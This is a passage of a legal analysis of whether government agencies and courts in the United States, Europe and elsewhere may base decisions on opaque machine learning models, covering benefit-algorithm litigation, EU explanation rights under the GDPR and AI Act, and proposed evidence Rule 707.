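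Bell is probably right about the truck rule, though the case about fine particles suggests that he may put slightly too much weight on intuition. A court might accept an odd-looking factor if the agency had careful studies that ruled out other explanations for it, but training a model to predict accidents does not rule them out. Coglianese and Lehr themselves acknowledge that machine learning will not give officials a causal reason for a policy. Part of Bell's objection is also unrelated to understanding, since refusing a license because of somebody's genes would trouble many people even if scientists knew exactly how those genes affected driving.

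An agency that skipped the grid and refused a license to anyone with a high score from the opaque model would be in a worse position. Drivers would not know what the rule required of them, and commenters could discuss only a description of the model and its test results.

A model is easier to defend when it supplies one estimate within a larger argument. The EPA has used its OMEGA program to estimate how carmakers would most likely comply with a proposed limit on greenhouse gas emissions. OMEGA does not use machine learning, but Bell treats it as a forerunner. If the EPA replaced OMEGA with an opaque model that forecast better, it would still justify the limit by weighing the expected benefit to public health against the cost. The forecast would be evidence for part of that argument, and the EPA could later compare it with what carmakers did.

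### One claim for disability benefits

The Social Security Administration already decides many disability claims with a kind of algorithm. In the last of five steps, the agency must determine whether enough jobs exist that the claimant could still do, and for many claims it looks up the answer in a printed grid of age, education and physical capacity. The Supreme Court upheld the grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), noting that claimants could present evidence about their own abilities and argue that the grid did not fit their case.

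Suppose the agency replaces the grid with an opaque model that is right more often. Bell accepts that more detailed rules should produce fewer wrong decisions, and that a model would treat similar claimants more consistently than hundreds of officials do. But a claimant can see that the grid doesn't account for her poor eyesight, for example, and can point this out. With the model, neither she nor the official who could override it knows whether it has already taken her eyesight into account.

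The agency's lawyers might cite *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that an agency can sometimes rely on an expert's testimony even if she refuses to produce all the data behind it. At a hearing on a former construction worker's disability claim, the expert testified that the economy had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that he could do. She said her figures came partly from her own surveys, which she would not hand over because they contained confidential client information. However, the claimant's lawyer could question her about the jobs and how she had counted them, and the judge hearing the claim could decide whether to believe her. The developer of an opaque model could explain how the team built it, but not why it gave a particular claimant a low score.

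A refusal letter that gave only the score and the model's success rate would probably fail. It might pass as a "brief statement of the grounds" under section 555(e), but the disability statute also requires a discussion of the evidence, which the letter would lack. The decision would not have this problem if an official made it from the medical reports and the agency used a model only to choose which claims to hear first. An official who relies heavily on the score but writes up the medical evidence falls between these two cases, and this practice is the most likely to escape review.

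Bell's objection to settling past facts from general patterns is weaker for disability claims, because the last step in deciding a claim is largely a prediction. The objection has much more force when the labor board must decide whether a manager punished a worker for joining a union, since the board can ask witnesses what happened.

### When the Constitution requires more

The Constitution's due process clauses require the government to use fair procedures before it deprives anyone of life, liberty or property. "Property" includes benefits the law entitles a person to, and many public jobs. Due process also binds states and school districts, while the Administrative Procedure Act covers only federal agencies.

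*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) is the main case on how much procedure is enough. Social Security had ended George Eldridge's disability benefits, and he argued that it should have given him a hearing first. The Supreme Court said that courts must weigh three things:

- what the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
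- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost, since he could have a full hearing later and recover any money the agency owed him.

*Mathews* partly supports Coglianese and Lehr's position. The Court said that the risk of error in most cases, not in rare exceptions, should shape the procedure, which makes a model's measured error rate directly relevant. But the Court was wary of relying on such figures alone. The reversal rate for the agency's decisions ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on how the parties counted, and the Court remarked that "bare statistics" rarely measure the fairness of a procedure well. It also relied on other safeguards. People in Eldridge's position could see all the information the agency used, and before ending benefits the agency told them its reasons and let them respond. An agency that offered a success rate in place of those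 reasons would remove one of the safeguards that persuaded the Court.

Three cases from the 2010s apply these ideas to algorithms. None of them involved a neural network.

Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher has improved students' test scores. A teacher could lose her job over low scores. SAS treated its source code as a trade secret, and the teachers' expert, who received limited access during the lawsuit, could not reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that the district had calculated their scores correctly. A data-entry mistake or a bug could make a score wrong, and the district was unwilling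 to correct a wrong score promptly because doing so could mean rerunning the whole analysis and changing other teachers' scores.

The judge rejected the teachers' separate claim that using the model was irrational. Under the very lenient test for such claims, even a rather inaccurate measure can be constitutional. In a settlement later that year, the district agreed not to fire teachers over scores they could not verify.

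The main fault in Houston was secrecy. With the code and the data, an expert could have recalculated a score and found an error. Disclosing an opaque model would have allowed the same check, because rerunning it would expose a wrong input or an arithmetic mistake, but a teacher still would not have known what she had supposedly done badly. The judge asked only for a way to verify the calculation. If he had required an explanation of the score, opaque models would face a much more serious problem.

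Idaho used a formula to set individual budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The formula was a fairly simple statistical calculation in a spreadsheet. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge found that the state had built it on badly flawed data and that the resulting budgets were arbitrary. He also found the appeals process inadequate, particularly for people who needed help to argue their case. Secrecy had hidden the problem, but even when the formula could be read, the state had no good evidence that it worked.

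Until 2016, Arkansas relied on nurses' judgment to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities should receive. It then switched to an algorithm that sorted people into categories using dozens of facts about their health. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, saw her care fall from 56 hours a week to 32. A federal judge found that the state's notices did not adequately explain to people why their hours had gone down. In a separate case, a state judge blocked the new system in 2018 because the state had not properly told the public about it before adopting it.

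The litigation revealed that the software handled diabetes incorrectly, and the state later admitted that it had also miscoded cerebral palsy. People could find these errors because they could read the algorithm's rules and compare them with the intended version. A similar error in an opaque model might have shown up only as unusually low hours for people with cerebral palsy, and somebody would have had to think to check that group.

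Houston, Idaho and Arkansas could each have fixed most of what the judges objected to and still used an algorithm. None of the decisions establishes that a public body must be able to explain a well-tested model if people can inspect its inputs and effectively appeal its results. A court applying *Mathews* to such a model would have to decide how many more mistakes claimants could correct with an explanation, which nobody had to measure in these three cases.

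### The humanities grants and ChatGPT

In 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, writers and museums, canceled about 1,400 grants worth more than $100 million. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, drove the cuts, targeting projects that it said conflicted with the president's orders on gender identity and on diversity, equity and inclusion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, the lead DOGE investigators admitted under questioning by the plaintiffs' lawyers that they had used ChatGPT.

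The American Council of Learned Societies and other scholarly groups sued. On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled for them without a trial and permanently barred the government from giving the terminations any effect, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Bloomberg Government reports that she found the terminations were not authorized by the NEH's governing statute and violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

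These grounds would apply equally if people had chosen the grants without ChatGPT. If the law does not authorize DOGE to cancel a grant, it makes no difference how DOGE picked it. If the government cancels grants because of the views they express, a faithful explanation of each ChatGPT answer would only make the violation easier to prove. The ruling is therefore a warning to agencies that give a chatbot an unlawful criterion, but it doesn't decide whether an agency may use an unexplained output for a lawful purpose.

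In another grant case, *Thakur v. Trump*, a federal judge in California ordered several agencies in June 2025 to restore research grants at the University of California, partly because their form letters gave no reason specific to each grant. That objection would apply equally to a chatbot's one-line verdict. But two months later, the Supreme Court made that objection harder to raise. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the Court indicated by five votes to four that challenges to canceled research grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. Judges there would more likely ask whether the government had broken an agreement than whether it had reasoned well.

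In the humanities case, lawyers were also able to question officials, an opportunity most people affected by a model will never have. Courts are more willing to allow this when a claim depends on a forbidden motive, as many free speech claims do. A disability claimant who argues only that the agency denied her benefits arbitrarily will usually have to rely on its written record, and if that record omits the model's score, she may never learn that the score existed.

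## What do European courts and laws require of public authorities?

European law requires public authorities to explain more than American law does. Two European courts have barred authorities from certain uses of algorithms that change their own rules, and people who face a fully automated decision generally have a right to an explanation of it. But these rules are narrower than people often assume, and none is a general ban on authorities using opaque models.

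### French limits on decisions by algorithm alone

In 2018 the French parliament passed a law to align the country's data protection rules with the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One article allowed authorities to make individual decisions, such as refusing a benefit, by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, which checks French laws against the constitution. They were especially worried about "self-learning" algorithms, which can revise the rules they apply. They argued that an authority using one would not know the rules behind its own decisions, and could not publish those rules beforehand or guarantee that they were lawful.

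In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), dated June 12, the judges upheld the article but read it narrowly. An authority may use an algorithm alone only to apply rules and criteria that it has defined in advance, and only under three conditions:

- It must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If it cannot describe how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not let the algorithm decide alone.
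- The person must be able to ask the authority to reconsider, and the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone when it does.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

The judges added that the authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the authority applied it to her. They concluded that an authority cannot base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

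The senators' complaint would have applied even to an accurate algorithm. If a self-revising algorithm decided 99% of housing benefit claims correctly, the authority still could not say which rules the algorithm had applied on a given day, or show that anyone with the power to make rules had approved them.

The ban covers only decisions that an algorithm makes alone, so an official may still take advice from a self-revising one. Most machine learning models do not revise themselves in use. Sybil's developers fixed its parameters after training, and an authority could likewise test and approve a fixed model. Such a model would probably comply with the ban on self-revision, but it would still conflict with the duty to explain, because nobody could tell the person in detail what the model had done with her data. It is also hard to see how an authority has defined its criteria in advance if training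 produced them and nobody can read them. The decision therefore restricts opaque models more than its best-known sentence suggests. A model could not decide disability claims alone in any case, because it would need health data.

*France* (Lanna, 2026) lists four further duties in French statutes: authorities must publish general information about their algorithms, mention them in individual decisions, give the person details on request, and disclose source code. *Case 2* (Lanna, 2026), part of a comparison of eleven legal systems in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, adds that the details include the data, the parameters and, where applicable, their weight in the person's case. An authority can easily supply these for a formula that calculates family allowances, but for a neural network it could disclose millions of weights without telling the person anything useful.

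### Why the EU's top court ruled out self-learning AI for passenger data

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU examined a directive that makes airlines give national authorities booking data, such as itineraries and payment details. A Belgian human rights group had challenged Belgium's law on the subject. Under the directive, a special unit in each country uses software to compare passengers with police databases and check bookings against "pre-determined criteria", in order to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A member of staff must review each hit individually before the unit may pass it on to the police or another authority.

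The court upheld the directive but ruled that it does not allow self-learning AI. Its first reason was that the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. If a system can change its criteria, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review, nobody has determined the criteria beforehand.

The court's second reason was that, with AI, it "might be impossible to understand the reason" for a hit. Staff could then not review the hit properly, and supervisors could not check that it was lawful. Because the passenger could not challenge the result as discriminatory, she might also lose her right to an effective remedy in court under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

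A self-learning system with far fewer false alarms would still have been unlawful, because better accuracy would not have removed either objection. The court knew that individual reviews in 2018 and 2019 had found that at least five out of six people flagged by the existing software were false alarms. The software's positive predictive value was therefore no higher than about 17%, close to the imaginary fraud detector's 16%. The court accepted this performance because staff had to check every hit and the software had helped identify some passengers who presented a risk.

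For example, a rule might flag passengers who pay cash for a one-way ticket on an unusual route. A reviewer could then find out that one of them bought a one-way ticket because he is moving abroad for a job. If an opaque model instead gives him a score of 0.93, she can look for other evidence against him, but she cannot test the grounds for the hit because she does not know what they are.

The court's point about discrimination depends less on being able to explain the model, because an auditor with the right data could compare an opaque model's error rates across ethnic groups. But a single passenger could hardly do this himself, and the audit would not tell him whether his own hit was discriminatory.

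The Court of Justice allows an authority to withhold the criteria and the program from a passenger while it is handling his case, but he must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. If he sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program operates. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

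The ruling interprets a single directive, and its first reason depends on that directive's wording. The ban describes systems that change without human review, so it does not clearly cover a model whose parameters the developers have fixed. The second reason applies more widely, because fixing the parameters does not make them readable. Article 47 applies whenever an authority acts under EU law, so someone flagged by a fixed opaque model in another field could make the same argument. But the court wrote only that opacity "may" deprive people of a remedy, and an authority could reply that its decision rested on other evidence that the person could contest.

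### The duty to give reasons

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights require EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. National authorities have similar duties under their own laws, and under general principles of EU law when they apply EU law. The reasons must let the person affected judge whether the decision is open to challenge and let a court review it, but they do not have to cover every detail of fact and law.

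A case about human experts shows how this duty might apply to a model. The Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope and asked for an exemption from customs duty. The European Commission refused because, it said, a European company made equivalent equipment. It had relied on a group of experts whose opinions it always followed, though the group lacked some of the relevant expertise. In 1991 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal, partly because the Commission had not properly explained why it considered the two microscopes equivalent. An agency that always follows a model and reports only the model's conclusion would be in much the same position.

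In 2020 the court ruled in the cases of visa applicants whom the Netherlands had refused because another country objected to them. It held that the Dutch authorities had to name that country and state the specific ground for refusal, along with the essence of the reasons where appropriate. An authority that acts on another body's conclusion must therefore find out enough about it to tell the people affected what the case against them is. The court later cited this judgment in the passenger case.

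Neither case required anyone to explain how an expert's or a foreign official's mind worked. *What's in the Box?*, a comparison of national laws led by Henrik Palmer Olsen of the University of Copenhagen, argues that the existing standards for human decisions should apply unchanged when an authority uses AI. Danish law, for example, requires an official to cite the legal rules, describe the main considerations behind any use of discretion and, where necessary, set out the important facts. An opaque model can draft a letter that contains all of this. The paper suggests a version of the Turing test in which experienced officials assess drafts without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them.

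This argument is right that the person mainly needs the rule and the facts, which she can check. It also avoids holding machines to a standard that no official could meet, as Zerilli and colleagues recommend. But the human standard, applied unchanged, may be harder for opaque models to meet than it sounds. As Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer explain in the German part of *Case 2*, German law lets an authority add missing reasons after a decision, but only reasons it had when it decided. If a low score caused a refusal and a language model then wrote a persuasive letter giving other reasons, the authority would be doing what German law forbids its officials to do. A blind comparison of drafts would not catch this, because it tests how good a letter is and not whether the letter gives the real reason for the decision.

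### National rulings on how much an authority must reveal

After a school reform in 2015, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools. Some teachers were sent far from home despite ranking well, and nobody could tell them why. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of teachers and held that the rule behind an algorithm must be "knowable". People must be able to learn who created the algorithm, how it decides, what it gives priority to and which data it uses, and judges must be able to review all of this. In further rulings that December, the court refused to let software companies rely on confidentiality. As Stefano D'Ancona recounts in the Italian part of *Case 2*, it reasoned that a company supplying a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

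An authority could disclose who built an opaque model, what data it was trained on and what it was trained to predict, but not the rule it applies. Read literally, the Italian standard therefore excludes opaque models, but Italian courts have not settled how literally to read it. In 2017 a court in Rome ruled that a description of the assignment algorithm was no substitute for its source code. In 2022 a court in Tuscany accepted an explanatory note, provided that it stated the parameters behind the decision and let the applicants understand the decision's factual and legal basis.

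The leading Dutch case concerned AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen from farms, roads and other sources will fall on protected nature areas. Authorities used its results when deciding on permits. In 2017 the Dutch Council of State warned that the program could become a "black box" to people affected by those decisions, and required authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the results fully, promptly and without waiting for a request. In 2018 the Council limited this duty mainly to the data an authority enters for the particular decision. Anyone who needs the program's standard data for an appeal has to ask for it.

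In 2020, the Hague District Court went further and struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a government system that combined data about benefits, taxes, housing and other matters to flag people who might be committing fraud. The court ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret because it feared that publication would help people evade detection. As a result, the judges could not check the government's claim that SyRI did not use deep learning.

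The Dutch court held that a SyRI flag could by itself significantly affect someone's private life, even though it led only to an investigation. American law generally does not count being investigated as a harm. An agency that uses an opaque model only to choose whom to investigate is therefore more open to legal challenge in the Netherlands than in America.

British courts have focused on whether people can test a model. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advised against prescribing certain drugs to people with mild Alzheimer's disease because it judged the drugs poor value for money. It based this judgment on a spreadsheet model, and gave the drug company Eisai a copy it could read but not run. In *Eisai v NICE* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working copy, so that Eisai could change the assumptions and see how the result changed.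 This remedy suits opaque models well, because outsiders can find a model's weaknesses by running it, without understanding how it works.

In *Savva v Kensington and Chelsea* (2010), a London council had used a points system to estimate how much money a disabled woman needed for her care. The Court of Appeal allowed the council to use the system as a starting point, but required reasons for the final sum. It said that in many cases the council could list the services a person needed, the hours they would take and the hourly cost. The person could then compare the budget with the price of their care, and would have little need to know where the points came from. If an opaque model replaced the points system, they could make this comparison just as easily, as long as someone still worked out the cost of the services.

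### What the GDPR entitles people to know

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if the law authorizes the decision and protects the person's interests. Public authorities usually need the third exception, which is why France had to pass a law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles anyone subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

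In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the court made it harder for an institution to escape these rules by having a person sign off on a machine's output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal the weights. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. But the lender did not know how the score was calculated, so the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A benefits agency whose staff nearly always follow a score could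 face the same argument, although the court did not say how much reliance is too much.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU decided what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting". The score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

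An expert appointed by a court in Vienna said CK should receive information including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the scores the agency had given under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice, however, recognized "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, but held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy it. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to enable the person to give her point of view and contest the decision, which she can't do with a formula she doesn't understand.

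The agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The court added that complexity does not excuse anyone from this duty. An agency that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

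These requirements seem to rule out fully automated decisions by opaque models, because nobody knows the principles such a model applies. But the Court of Justice also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which anyone who can run an opaque model can work out. If the agency found that CK would have passed after two more years at the same address, that statement would be true of the model, and she could check whether the agency had her address history right. It would still be only part of the explanation, because many different changes might have reversed the result and the agency could choose to report the one that looked most innocent.

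The GDPR's rules may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* notes that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Until the two sides adopt a final text, Articles 15 and 22 apply as the court has interpreted them.

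### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. An annex lists the uses that count as high-risk, including many of those that matter most to public authorities, such as deciding who gets benefits, assessing asylum claims and evaluating evidence in criminal cases.

Article 13 requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The companies must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The phrase "where applicable" allows for opaque models, as "when available" does in the FDA's transparency principles.

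Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from whoever used an AI system to make a decision about them, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it also covers decisions that an official made with a system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, and it does not cover most medical devices, which come under a different annex.

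Article 86 does not clearly require an explanation of the output itself. Suppose a benefits agency tells a claimant that a model marked her claim as doubtful, and that an official then refused it because a medical report shows she can do her old job. The agency has described the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, even if nobody knows why the model marked her claim. But if the official relied only on the model's score, that score is the main element of the decision, and the agency would struggle to give her a meaningful explanation because it cannot explain the score.

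The timetable has changed too. The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, just before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 13 and Article 14 on human oversight, now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the annex's list of uses. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

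Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so this postponement does not mention it, and on its face it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that defines them is among those postponed. An authority could argue that until December 2027 no system legally counts as high-risk, so nobody can use Article 86. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the annex, which already lists the uses it covers. Until a court settles this, the claimant would do better to rely on the GDPR or national law.

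### One refused license in eleven legal systems

For a comparison in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, experts considered the same imaginary case. Ms. Tramp applies to a local authority for a license to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the authority refuses the license, saying only that granting it would be against the public interest. It also refuses her access to the program. The experts had to say whether a court would order the authority to reveal how the program works, and whether officials could make the refusal valid by giving their own reasons during the trial.

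The table gives eight of the answers set out in *Case 2*.

| Legal system | Access to the program | Reasons supplied during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | No source code unless it is in the case file | Cannot cure the refusal, but the court decides the application itself |
| China | The factors and general logic; also the code, unless secrecy prevails | Not allowed |
| EU institutions | Possibly the program, or at least its structure and logic | Probably not accepted |
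| Germany | Meaningful information about the logic | Only reasons the authority actually had |
| Italy | Source code | Allowed, but the court may still annul the refusal |
| Netherlands | Data specific to her case; other data on request | Allowed, and the refusal may stay in effect |
| United Kingdom | Uncertain if a company's secrets are at stake | May clarify the original reasons, not replace them |
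| United States | Probably a general explanation, or nothing if a company built it | Not allowed |

The experts largely agree that "contrary to the public interest" is not an adequate reason, and none of them suggests that the authority could defend the refusal by proving that the program is usually right. They disagree more about what Ms. Tramp would gain by winning. A Dutch court could annul the refusal, accept better reasons from the authority, and leave her without a license. An Austrian court would decide for itself whether she should have one, so it would not need to understand the program.

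The German answer is the strictest on opaque models. Current German law does not allow fully automated decisions where an authority has discretion, so the refusal would be unlawful regardless of how the program worked. If the law did allow such decisions, the German experts say, the authority would have to find out the true reasons for the program's output, and disclosing the source code would not be enough. If the authority could not give reasons because the program was opaque, the court would forbid it to use the program when it decided again. Even so, Ms. Tramp would not get her license if the licensing rules clearly required a refusal.

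China's rules are fairly close to Europe's. An authority that refuses a license must give reasons that address the legal conditions for it. In a 2021 case, a housing bureau in Yuyao refused a license to sell liquefied petroleum gas, stressing that the gas is explosive and toxic. The high court of Zhejiang province ruled against the bureau because it had not produced evidence that the applicant failed to meet the legal conditions. A refusal based on an AI program's general finding that applicants like Ms. Tramp cause trouble would presumably fail for the same reason. Chinese data protection law would also let her reject a decision made by a machine alone and demand one that involves a person.

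The American experts expect Ms. Tramp to lose because of trade secret protection if a private company built the program. They rely on *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case in which a criminal defendant could not see how a commercial tool had calculated his risk score. But the Houston teachers' case suggests that a public body may have to stop using a secret score against people who cannot check it.

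Spain faced the same conflict over BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a transparency group, asked the government for the source code. Two courts refused to order its release, citing intellectual property and the risk of cyberattacks, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio. BOSCO applies eligibility rules that people wrote, so Civio can compare the code with the law. Civio could not make that comparison with an opaque model, even if the government disclosed it.

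## May a court admit machine output that no witness can explain?

An American judge may let a jury see machine output that no witness can explain. How closely she examines it beforehand depends largely on how it is presented. If an expert relies on the output, the judge must find that the method behind it is probably reliable. If the output comes in through an ordinary witness, or through paperwork alone, she may apply a much easier test. The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence has tried to close this gap but has not settled on a rule. Admitting the output lets the jury weigh it but does not settle whether it is enough for a verdict.

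### How judges screen expert evidence

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected an early lie detector because scientists had not generally accepted it. Most American courts came to use that test, and some states still do. The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a lawsuit over birth defects that two families blamed on a drug for morning sickness. Judges now have to decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. The Court suggested that they consider:

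- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how people use it;
- whether experts in the field generally accept it.

None of these factors is decisive, and judges can adapt them to the type of expertise. The overall test is in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires whoever calls an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

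An opaque model could do well on most of the *Daubert* factors, which largely concern its track record. The last part of Rule 702 is harder to satisfy. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court said that judges need not accept a conclusion connected to the data only by the expert's own word. An expert who reports a model's score, and can say only that the model is usually right, comes close to offering just her word. She would have to show that the current case resembles cases where the model did well.

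An expert who uses a machine may be unable to answer questions about it in court. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court heard from an expert who had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his estimate of a trust's losses. He could not remember what he had asked it or explain how it worked. The judge asked Copilot a similar question three times and got three slightly different answers, all close to $950,000. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should hold a hearing on its reliability.

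### Evidence from someone who only pressed the button

Rule 702 governs expert testimony, so a party that offers a printout without an expert may need only to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims. This standard is low, because the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. For the output of a process or system, Rule 901(b)(9) suggests evidence that describes the process and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a written certificate from a qualified person to replace a live witness.

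Suppose a police employee uploads a picture from a shop's security camera to a facial recognition program, which returns the defendant's name. She can truthfully testify about which picture she uploaded and what appeared on her screen without knowing how often the program is wrong. If a human examiner had matched the picture to the defendant, the judge would have applied Rule 702. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) uses facial recognition as its example of evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button", and concludes that Rule 702 does not clearly apply.

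The rule against hearsay does not require a witness to explain machine output either. It generally keeps out statements that people made outside court, because the other side cannot cross-examine them. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally reentering the United States said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors produced a Google Earth image with a marker at the agents' recorded coordinates, north of the border. The appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay, because a program had placed it and only a person can make a hearsay statement. The judges acknowledged that machines can malfunction but left that problem to the rules on authentication.

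A careful judge could still exclude the facial recognition printout. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on specialized knowledge, and she could treat the match as such an opinion. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) discusses how judges can apply the existing rules, but Grossman and Grimm have also urged the committee to adopt new ones. Existing law lets a judge demand proof of reliability but does not clearly require her to do so.

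### The history of proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed a new Rule 707 as a solution. In its May 2025 report, it recommended publishing a draft for comment, after a vote of eight to one (UIC Law Library, *Proposed New FRE 707*). Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a witness would be subject to them (National Law Review, *Decoding Proposed Rule 707*, 2025). The draft exempted simple scientific instruments (Steptoe, *AI in the Courtroom*).

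The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the draft when the judiciary's main rules committee considered it that June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. But the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

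Both sides have an interest, since the department's prosecutors offer such evidence and the ACLU often supports defendants. Published rulings may not show who is right, because a judge will have nothing to rule on if a defense lawyer does not realize that she can object to a printout.

The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments, according to its May 2026 agenda book. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) reported that lawyers at the January 15 hearing were skeptical. But the American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that parties should not be able to use AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts.

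Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, pointed out that it would literally cover any computer printout (WLF 2026). Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer machine output without an expert witness. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Written testimony for the January 15 hearing urged the committee to write standards specifically for machines, since Rule 702 is worded for human experts. The committee was reluctant because the same output could then face different standards depending on whether an expert presented it.

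On May 7, 2026, the committee considered a new draft that covers only "artificial intelligence". It agreed that the draft would need another round of public comment, but decided to wait until technology experts had examined it that autumn. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the purpose of the autumn symposium as deciding whether the rule was necessary and, if so, how to make it workable.

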